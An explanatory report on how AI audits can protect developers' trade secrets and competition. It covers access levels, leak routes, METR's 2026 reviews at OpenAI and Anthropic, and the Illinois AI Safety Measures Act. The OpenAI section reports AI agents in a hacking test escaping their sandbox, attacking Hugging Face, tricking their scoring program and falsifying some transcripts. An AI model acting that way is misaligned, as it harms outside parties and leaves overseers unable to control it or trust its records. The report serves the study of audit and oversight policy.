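# Subsidies and regulated processes for AI audits that protect trade secrets and competition

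## What an AI auditor needs to see and what a developer wants kept secret

An AI audit checks an artificial intelligence system, or the company behind it, against stated criteria. The auditor might test whether a lending model treats two groups of applicants alike, whether a chatbot helps people build weapons, or whether a company follows its own safety rules. The form comes from older trades, above all financial auditing, where an outsider reads a company's private records and tells the public whether it can rely on the company's statements. Lawmakers have taken an interest in AI audits. In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, published *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, which lists proposals for independent audits of particular uses, private bodies that certify models, government approval before release, and assessors who work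 inside AI companies.

An auditor can judge only what it can see, and much of what it needs to see is information the developer hides from rivals. Audits also cost money and require careful handling of sensitive material, which large companies and large audit firms can manage more easily than small ones. Anyone designing an audit system must therefore decide who may see what, who pays and who picks the auditor, and these decisions affect which companies can stay in business.

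*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of audit systems in American industries, uses the conventional division of audits into three types. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, a customer, or someone the customer hires, examines a supplier, usually to check whether it has kept to a contract. In a third-party audit, an outside body examines an AI system or its developer against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The auditee is the company whose system or conduct the auditor examines. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), most third-party audits of algorithms today come from organisations that are separate from the auditee but paid by it.

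### A hiring model under audit

Larkfield, an invented company, has forty employees and one product, a model that reads and scores job applications. Employers interview the applicants with high scores. A new law requires an outside audit of whether the scores disadvantage women, so Larkfield hires an auditor.

The least an auditor asks for is black-box access, which lets it send inputs to a model and read the outputs but see nothing else. It can then submit pairs of applications that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's, and compare the scores. A rival with the same access could collect enough questions and answers to train an imitation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites earlier research in which outsiders with ordinary query access worked out characteristics of a model and extracted some of its training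 data.

With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine every score, and its activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to a particular score. The auditor could then look for an internal signal that tracks an applicant's sex even after Larkfield has deleted the names. But a rival with a copy of the weights could run the model without having paid to train it. Grey-box access gives the auditor only some internal information, such as the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next words. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that an evaluator can work out a model's size and architecture from such probabilities. Goyal and colleagues found that how much an auditor gains from deeper access depends on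 the question being investigated.

The auditor will also want the training data, which is several hundred thousand past applications and the employers' decisions on them. If those employers favoured men, the model probably does too. A competitor with access to the data would see where Larkfield got the applications and how it cleaned and labelled them, which may be a small company's main advantage. The auditor can learn from Larkfield's own test results whether the company knew of a problem and what it told customers. A competitor could use those results to see which methods Larkfield had tried and dropped, and avoid repeating the failed experiments.

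Internal documents and staff interviews let an auditor examine the company as well as the model. Design notes, incident reports and meeting minutes show who decided to release the model and on what evidence. They also contain customers' names, prices and plans. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists release schedules among the commercial information a review could leak. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says auditors may need interviews because written procedures do not show how people work in practice. An engineer who answers candidly may reveal know-how that the company has never written down.

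In practice, auditors seldom get most of this. Brundage and colleagues looked at outside assessments of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They report that, as of January 2026, evaluators rarely if ever received training data, model internals or even basic documentation of how a company trained its model.

### What counts as a secret

A trade secret is information that is valuable because rivals do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Larkfield's weights easily meet this definition if the company guards them. The requirement of reasonable steps helps explain why developers want auditors to sign nondisclosure agreements, since a company that shows its secrets to outsiders without one would have trouble claiming that it protected them. Secrecy matters more because companies have patented little of their AI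 technology, as Farley and Lansang (2025) note in *AI Auditing*. Unlike a patented invention, a trade secret loses its protection once it becomes public.

Trade secret protection has limits. Farley and Lansang take up legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that the state grants trade secret rights and may narrow them in the interest of fair dealing. In 1937, for example, the US Supreme Court upheld a law that made fertiliser producers print a chemical analysis on every package. Some of what a developer wants to hide also has no claim to protection. If the audit finds that Larkfield's model marks women down, the company will want to keep that quiet, but it would have trouble arguing publicly that the flaw is a competitive asset.

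Another reason to withhold the old applications is privacy, since they contain the names and work histories of applicants who never agreed to an audit. A nondisclosure agreement protects Larkfield's interests but does little for the applicants. Larkfield can help protect them by removing identifying details or by letting the auditor run its tests without reading individual records.

Developers also keep some information secret for security reasons. Suppose Larkfield has a filter that catches applicants who hide instructions to the model in invisible text. A description of the filter would help applicants cheat, even if no competitor wanted it. The risks are greater for frontier developers, because an evaluator may learn how to get around the safeguards against dangerous misuse. Export controls may also restrict which foreign nationals can see certain information. Farley and Lansang add that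 the workings of some advanced systems could be both trade secrets and national-security secrets.

It helps to keep these grounds separate, because a company can use the label "trade secret" for all of them. *Secrecy Without Oversight*, a 2025 opinion piece by Gauci, a partner in a Maltese law firm, complains that companies can claim secrecy even for basic facts about how a system works. He is encouraged by a February 2025 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice on a credit-scoring company that had refused to explain its method to a person it had scored. He reads the ruling to mean that a supervisory authority or a court, not the company, must decide whether the law protects the information.

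### Four ways for a secret to escape

Once the auditor has seen Larkfield's material, the secrets in it can leak to a competitor that uses the same auditor, become public through the audit report, be released by a government that has a duty to disclose what it holds, or be stolen because of weak security.

An auditor that understands hiring models will probably have other clients who build them. An auditor who saw at Larkfield that one unusual way of cleaning the data removed most of the bias will remember it when working for the next client, even if no files change hands. Charnock and colleagues describe this as an inadvertent transfer of tacit knowledge. Brundage and colleagues mention the same worry, but they also see a benefit in auditors carrying good safeguards from one developer to another. The line between a safety lesson worth spreading and a trade secret is not obvious. Companies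 negotiating a merger use "clean teams", whose members may read the other side's confidential material but stay out of decisions in which it could give an unfair advantage. An audit firm could separate its staff in a similar way. Raji and colleagues suggest that an auditor who sells an auditee's information to competitors could lose its credentials. That would deter sales but would not stop auditors from using what they remember.

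A leak through a published report is easier to foresee, because explaining why the scores favour men may require the auditor to explain how the model produces them. The usual answer is redaction, which means removing protected passages before someone else receives the report. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, and let the company publish a summary if the auditor attests that it is fair. The attestation matters because a developer who controls the redactions can also remove unfavourable findings.

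HireVue, which sells hiring software, exercised such control over an audit it commissioned from the consultancy ORCAA. The audit covered the documentation of a single candidate assessment and did not independently evaluate HireVue's data or models. According to Raji and colleagues, HireVue managed how the results were communicated to the public and made people sign a nondisclosure agreement before reading them. Farley and Lansang write that ORCAA could not rebut the allegation that the audit's narrow scope made it misleading.

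A regulator that receives an audit report may have to make it public, because many governments must release records on request unless an exemption applies. An exemption for trade secrets can be weaker than a company expects. In 2018 the supreme court of Washington state ruled on data, broken down by postal code, that the ride-hailing company Lyft had given to the city of Seattle. According to Farley and Lansang's summary of the ruling, the data were probably a trade secret, but the city could still release them unless this would clearly be against the public interest and do substantial and irreparable harm. Gauci distinguishes public disclosure from confidential disclosure to an authority that is legally required to keep the material closed, which European courts and competition regulators already practise. A law that sends audit reports to a government office therefore needs to specify which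 kind of disclosure applies.

Secrets can be stolen from an auditor even if its report is careful and disclosure laws are narrow. If the auditor keeps Larkfield's training data on a laptop, the laptop becomes a target, and perhaps an easier one than Larkfield's own servers. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, though the figure covers third parties in general, not auditors specifically. They propose on-site reading rooms, escorts, and a log of every file each person opens, all of which are familiar from other sensitive industries. Charnock and colleagues add temporary accounts that expire automatically, and interfaces that let an evaluator use some white-box tools without direct access to the weights.

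### What auditors in other industries may see

Auditors in other fields have already dealt with organizations that want to keep information secret. Raji and colleagues compared five design features of thirteen existing audit systems, including those for company accounts, organic food, children's products, clinical trials and nursing homes.

The first of these, scope, covers which companies face an audit and against what criteria. The survey favours narrow questions, because an auditor can more easily assess whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of housing law than answer "Is there bias?" A scope can also be too narrow. CDT thinks this happened with a 2021 New York City law on audits of hiring tools, which seems to have done little to change what employers do. Independence covers who selects the auditor, who pays, and whether the auditor must be replaced after some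 years. Pymetrics, another seller of hiring software, helped frame the questions in what its auditors called a "cooperative audit". According to the survey, this compromised the auditors' independence.

Privileges are the special rights an auditor needs, chiefly access to premises, records and data, along with legal protection against retaliation. Professional standards set out how to conduct an audit and who is qualified to do so. The last feature covers what follows the audit, including whether the auditor can recommend changes, whether the public sees the result, and whether anyone has to act on it. The features depend on one another. Raji and colleagues argue that a third-party audit may be no different in practice from a company auditing itself when the auditee picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may see, and faces few consequences afterwards.

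All thirteen systems give the auditor some access to material that would otherwise stay confidential. Verifiers of greenhouse-gas reports in California see emissions and product data and interview staff, and government auditors of clinical trials read patient records. In six of the ten third-party systems, the auditee chooses and pays a private auditor, who must be accredited. Raji and colleagues conclude that protecting proprietary information is not a good reason to keep AI auditors out, since access need not be direct or complete. They cite the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests facial recognition models through a purpose-built interface that protects the models.

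The analogy to nursing homes is weaker for some material, such as model weights. A competitor could not quickly reproduce a nursing home from its records, but a copy of Larkfield's weights would give a competitor the entire product. The survey is good evidence that an auditee's secrets need not rule out an audit, but it is much less useful for deciding whether an auditor should ever take the weights off-site.

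### Two markets

Audit rules affect competition in two markets, the one in which developers sell AI systems and the one in which auditors sell audits.

Many of a developer's audit costs do not shrink with its size, because someone still has to negotiate the nondisclosure agreement, set up secure access and sit with the auditors. Homewood and colleagues conclude that smaller AI companies, which have less money and fewer managers to spare, may be unable to afford outside reviews. Public money can ease this difficulty, and programmes in Britain and Singapore have tried to use it that way. When audits are voluntary, developers who pay for them can also lose ground to those who skip them. A legal duty on all developers removes that disadvantage, but a large company can still spread the fixed costs over far greater sales. However, Brundage and colleagues expect a good audit to help a seller stand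 out when governments and regulated industries choose suppliers, and that may be worth most to a little-known company.

The problem with auditors is that there are so few. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues counted only a small number of specialised private evaluators of frontier AI, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government bodies. A newcomer needs scarce technical staff, secure premises and enough capital to survive a lawsuit from an unhappy client. Accreditation would be a further hurdle, though Raji and colleagues prefer it to a government licence, partly because licensing tends to reduce the supply of services while the evidence that it improves quality is mixed. In product testing, demand did produce qualified laboratories, and startups still enter to test for new hazards, but a handful of large organisations dominate because they can spread the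 cost of accreditations, engineers and equipment over many kinds of product. AI auditing could become similarly concentrated. Even the least demanding review that Homewood and colleagues outline has one of the Big Four accounting firms as the reviewer. A market with three or four auditors would also make secrets harder to keep, because Larkfield and its closest rival would quite likely share an auditor. The guarded rooms and vetted staff that reassure them both would raise the cost of setting up another audit firm.

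## Two outside reviews run on the companies' terms

In the second half of 2026, the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic each let outsiders examine records that AI companies usually keep private. OpenAI opened its records on how its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction, had broken into another company's computers. Anthropic opened its records on how much AI was speeding up its own research. Both admitted staff from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. No law required either company to open its records, and each agreed on the terms with its reviewers.

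### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack into software, in a closed environment with some safeguards switched off. The agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Many of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and got into parts of its systems. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that it noticed suspicious activity on July 19, alerted Hugging Face the next day and told the public on July 21.

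On July 29, two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, arrived at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues later listed the limits on the team's work: three researchers, six days, seven questions agreed in advance, no queries to the main model involved, and OpenAI's right to redact any non-public information. The list is accurate, but details in the team's report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), make some of these limits look milder and others more serious.

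OpenAI originally gave the researchers two of the six days. It invited them back in early August, after their first report raised questions about how the company had put the data together, and again in mid-August, after their second report pointed out gaps. On the last visit, it gave them a fuller set of transcripts. The researchers had no power to demand the extra days or transcripts, but OpenAI provided them when asked.

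The seven questions all concerned the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, explains in a summary with the same title that the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI also chose the dates, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts the team read came from July 7 or later.

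These exclusions matter because OpenAI had received warnings. According to its technical report, agents began leaving each other messages in May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert and staff traced the activity to a hacking test, but the employees on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On July 5 staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They made repairs, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, a day before the events that led to the breach. OpenAI concedes that some signals could have triggered an earlier response. An outside investigator would normally ask whether the staff acted reasonably, but METR's team had no mandate to find out. OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings, so METR's review was not quite the "sole external investigation" that Goyal and colleagues call it, although CrowdStrike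 worked as OpenAI's adviser.

The main model was an internal research prototype. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. Without access to the model, the team could not rerun the agents under slightly different conditions to see what had set them off. It did get plenty of data and computing power, including more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning, and free use of OpenAI's models that METR valued at roughly $400,000. Goyal and colleagues have tested by experiment when such resources can make up for missing access. The team could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so it left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. It mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in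 the attack, though Greenblatt puts its share of the activity at only about 5 percent.

OpenAI agreed from the start that the team could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could strike out anything else that was not already public. It used this right mainly on the agents' reasoning, which rivals could study or use to train an imitation. The team's private report to OpenAI quoted more than a hundred passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased others in curly brackets. They also state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, so readers can see roughly where the gaps are.

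Despite its limits, the investigation revealed a good deal to the public. About 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Satter reported for Reuters that the second figure had not been published before and that OpenAI confirmed both numbers. The team also found that many agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and were trying to trick the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Some had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7 percent of the transcripts the team examined contained small falsifications, which matters to anyone deciding how far to trust the records AI agents leave.

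### The assessment at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic lasted longer and went deeper into the company's secrets. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the assessment, reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked there from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic showed it. The list includes measurements from successive stages of training, the computing power spent on each stage, test scores of unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. This is some of the most useful information a competitor could get about a frontier developer.

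METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was far from certain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Its main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than those of its rivals. METR also guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

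The published assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens with a statement about redactions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR reported that its findings did depend heavily on it. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and says some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the secret information.

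Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is an ordinary commercial reason, since a company that finds a faster way to improve its models does not want rivals to copy it. It is also a safety reason for anyone who thinks that AI is advancing too fast, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in September. Both reasons justify the same redactions, and an outsider cannot tell which one led Anthropic to make a particular redaction.

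Anyone can test the models that Anthropic has released and work out their rate of improvement. But Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone could also fit one sudden jump in an otherwise unchanged pace. The steady acceleration shows up only when the scores of unreleased models are included, and readers must take those scores on trust. The 80 percent estimate is a judgement that readers cannot reconstruct. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would have helped outsiders judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to read it. Other experts' opinions would have been especially useful here, but those experts cannot see the evidence.

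The assessment also let METR compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that Anthropic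 might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's public statement was not false, but readers could easily take "less than double" to mean "well short of double". Only someone with both versions could have noticed the difference. Anthropic could have redacted the comparison under the terms but did not.

### How the reviews compare with a proposed standard

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) offers a standard for judging both reviews, although it is not entirely independent of METR, where three of its many authors work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check developers' claims and practices on deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They want audits to cover the whole company, including the models it uses only internally, and to be repeated after a major release or a serious incident. To keep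 auditors honest, the paper proposes an accreditation scheme and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. The nonprofit's standards would need government approval. Governments could create demand for audits by requiring them from the AI companies they buy from.

The paper's four AI Assurance Levels indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard level 1 as the best existing practice and a suitable minimum for frontier AI. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at risks across the company. At level 4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues do not think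 levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet.

The OpenAI investigation fits level 1 best. The team saw raw material that outsiders rarely see, but OpenAI assembled it, and the agreement excluded the company's own conduct from the review. METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closer to level 2, because METR combined internal data with interviews and examined a question about the company as a whole. The assessment still covered only one kind of risk, and METR relied on Anthropic's records for most of its figures.

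Both reviews do better on payment than on control. METR took no fee from either company, which avoids the worry that an auditor will go easy on a paying client. But it accepted free use of both companies' models, and METR says on its website that AI companies supply such access for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. Donors pay for the rest. According to METR's list of updates, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Donations spent this way work as an audit subsidy, meaning public or pooled money, or a service in kind, that lowers the cost of being audited or of becoming an auditor. Here the subsidy went to two of the world's richest AI companies. A small developer has little chance of getting the same attention from METR, and an audit firm that relies on fees would struggle to compete with a free service.

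Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as new issues come up, and they would let the company correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. OpenAI's role went further. Besides redacting, it gave feedback that led the researchers to change the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report. The researchers disclose this, and admit in a footnote that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. Such pressure exists even when the company doesn't pay the reviewers.

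Both reviews produced a redacted public version, but no regulator had a right to the full report. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full reports to boards and sometimes to regulators. Goyal and colleagues note that California's law defines safety incidents so narrowly that the Hugging Face breach did not have to be reported. In Anthropic's case, Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's call for Congress to subpoena the company. A subpoena would give public officials the evidence without publishing it.

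Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditing is the right model for now. Cotra, a METR researcher who took part in the OpenAI investigation, argues that developers' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify, so outsiders should produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Rivals learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing them privately is socially and legally difficult. Publishing evidence also lets other scientists judge whether the evaluators did good work. Cotra thinks that a careful reader of the OpenAI report can interpret the incident about as well as its authors can. This is not true of the Anthropic assessment, which leaves out most of the key evidence. If Cotra is right, sending full reports to boards and regulators would solve only part of the problem, since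 other developers and independent scientists would still not see them.

### The case for voluntary terms, and the reply

The companies gave outsiders more than any law then required. Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Its alternative is to give evaluators deep access and let them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Without a right to redact, Anthropic would probably have shown METR much less. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no report without them.

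Voluntary terms also did not prevent criticism. In May 2026 METR published a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and said that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic kept working with METR and gave it more access a few months later. OpenAI also allowed more outside scrutiny after the Hugging Face investigation. Safeguards had been off limits in August, but in October METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses.

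Companies also have to trust the auditor with what they reveal. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it holds the secrets of competing companies. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to it by codename. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to some public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer that can choose its evaluator and limit what information leaves the company has some protection against such attacks.

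The reply is that the audited company set the limits and could have set tighter ones. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot take back, and is socially too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. The essay came out before the November assessment, which showed that METR would publish an unwelcome finding about Anthropic, but the essay's point about authority still stands. Anthropic has since given six METR employees continuing access to its offices and internal tools, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees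 Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the company kept the power to require some redactions.

The two reviews support the companies more on access and their critics more on scope. Both companies showed METR valuable secrets, and nothing in the record suggests that a rival gained from it. But OpenAI kept its own handling of the warnings out of the investigation, and Anthropic withheld the evidence that METR found most persuasive. If the law required such reviews, the company would no longer choose the questions, and an investigator would have less reason to worry about being invited back. But the company might then hand over only what the law listed, whereas OpenAI's two extra invitations in August went beyond what it had first agreed to.

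## Illinois: a compulsory audit under the developer's secrecy rules

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to undergo outside audits, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic could each have refused to give METR access. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) on July 6, 2026. WAND, an Illinois television station, reported that the Senate had passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House unanimously. It is the first American law to require outside audits of frontier developers. It also lets the developer restrict how the auditor works and redact the report before anyone else reads it.

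### Which companies, and which promises

The audit duty applies to a company that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Larkfield, the forty-person company with the hiring model, meets neither condition. Suppose Calder, another invented company, has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and had gross revenue of $2 billion in 2027. Calder must hire an auditor in 2028 and in every later year that it still exceeds both thresholds. A company that crosses them later has 90 days before the duty begins.

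Calder must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a written account of how it manages catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For example, the model might help someone make a biological weapon, or might itself carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The framework must cover ten topics, including the protection of unreleased weights and the company's internal use of its own models, but Calder decides what to promise on each.

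The auditor checks whether Calder kept those promises. *Show Your Work* (2026), a paper from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights that defends the law, calls this a relatively modest audit because the auditor does not judge how capable the model is or whether the safeguards are good enough. The narrow scope makes secrets easier to protect. To find out whether Calder ran the tests it promised before a release, an auditor needs the test records and the minutes of the decision, but probably not a copy of the model's weights.

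The drawback is that Calder writes the criteria for its own audit. The NYU center complains that some developers' existing frameworks contain phrases such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which an auditor cannot meaningfully check. The Act may encourage more such phrases, because developers risk a fine for breaking their own frameworks and a vague framework is hard to break.

The compulsory audit covers only one section of the Act, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes, although some law firms' summaries describe it as covering the whole Act. That section contains the framework, the transparency reports that accompany new models, and a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who can compare a company's public statements with its private ones, as METR did at Anthropic, will therefore have a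 legal reason to do so. The duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the compulsory audit does not cover them.

### Hiring the auditor

Calder chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and Calder may not make the payment, or its size, depend on the results. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and show that it is competent, which includes having experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm can therefore qualify by bringing in specialists, although the word "experience" may exclude a firm that has never done so.

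The independence rules have gaps. The Act does not define "financial interest". Shares in Calder would surely count, but a large consulting contract or free use of a developer's models, which METR received from OpenAI, might not. Calder never has to change auditors and may replace one whose report it disliked, so an auditor may worry about being rehired even if its fee does not depend on this year's findings. However, the report must name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain how the auditor handles such conflicts.

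### What the auditor may see and keep

The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the Act requires Calder to publish. METR had no such right at OpenAI or Anthropic. But the Act does not specify who decides what is reasonably necessary or how the two sides settle a disagreement. Calder could be fined if it withheld so much that no proper audit took place, but only the state's Attorney General can bring that case.

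In return, Calder may impose security protocols on the auditor. The Act mentions restrictions on taking notes and on copying, retaining or removing materials, and requirements to review materials on site and keep them confidential. Calder may add other measures if they protect its trade secrets and confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. Homewood and colleagues proposed on-site reading rooms for voluntary reviews, but in Illinois the developer can impose such measures without the agreement of the auditor or the state. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers to decide early which restrictions they need and to write them into the auditor's contract.

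These restrictions are hard to reconcile with the auditing standards that the Act requires the auditor to follow. Auditors normally keep working papers that record what they examined, what tests they ran and how they reached their conclusions. Another auditor can use these papers to check the work, and the original auditor can use them to defend it. James and Chase Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company, write in *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (The Korea Times, 2026) that every mature assurance profession comes to expect "documentation another professional can reproduce". An auditor who is not allowed to take proper notes, or to keep them, cannot provide this documentation. The Act does not specify whether the standards or the developer's restrictions take precedence.

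The wording partly favors the auditor. A power to restrict note-taking arguably does not include a power to forbid it. The limits on copying, retaining and removing apply to "materials", which could mean Calder's own documents and not what the auditor writes about them. Legislators also seem to have expected auditors to have working papers, because the Act exempts an auditor's "work papers, notes, or derivative documents" from public-records requests if they reach the state. On this reading, the auditor could take away a description of each test and a list of the documents behind each finding, while the documents stayed in a locked room at Calder.

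On a stricter reading, the working papers would have to stay at Calder too. If someone later challenged the audit, the auditor would need Calder's permission to look up its own evidence, and the Act does not oblige Calder to preserve those papers. An auditor that found this unacceptable could refuse the job, or state in the report that it could not properly document its work. Unless the state steps in, developers and auditors may settle the question contract by contract. The NYU center suggests that the state's emergency-management agency, which administers the Act, could issue non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins. A trial would also show whether anyone can do the work under these restrictions.

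### From the signed report to the public one

The auditor must report whether Calder has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess Calder's internal controls in detail. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, Calder must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report on its website, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General.

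Calder makes the redactions itself. It may remove what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The published version must describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as the need for secrecy allows. Calder may restrict the auditor to protect confidential business information, but it may not redact the report on that ground. It could therefore forbid the auditor to copy a document that contains a planned release date, but it could not remove the date from the report merely because it was commercially sensitive.

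Embarrassment is not a ground for redaction either, though developers will be tempted to treat it as one. Cooley, a law firm, warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing weak governance or gaps between a company's policies and its practice. A developer that redacts too much risks a fine for publishing a document that does not comply with the Act, but the officials who would have to notice receive the same redacted copy as the public, and the same redactions apply if they ask for access to the report. DLA Piper concludes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version, whereas under the European Union's Digital Services Act, regulators receive the full audit reports of large online platforms.

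The Act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, although it gives the state no explicit right to obtain them. Calder might hand one over voluntarily. The Attorney General could presumably also seek one in a lawsuit, since Calder must keep the unredacted report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward. The exemption would then protect Calder from what happened to Lyft, when a court ruled that Seattle might have to release the company's data.

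An earlier draft, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 11, would have let the agency and the Attorney General see the report on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. A second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed eight days later, removed that access and added the developer's power to restrict the auditor. But it also introduced the rules on financial interests, pay and expertise, and delayed the first audits from 2027 to 2028. Tech Jack Solutions, citing Capitol News Illinois, says that the state agency, the advocacy group Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans had input on the amendments. It does not say who asked for which change.

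The final text contains one slow check on redactions. Each auditor may see the unredacted versions of everything Calder has published under the Act, including the previous year's audit report, and must check compliance with the section that contains the redaction rules. Calder's auditor in 2029 could therefore report that Calder removed passages in 2028 without good reason. But this would happen a year later, the auditor might be the same firm as in 2028, and Calder would redact the new report too.

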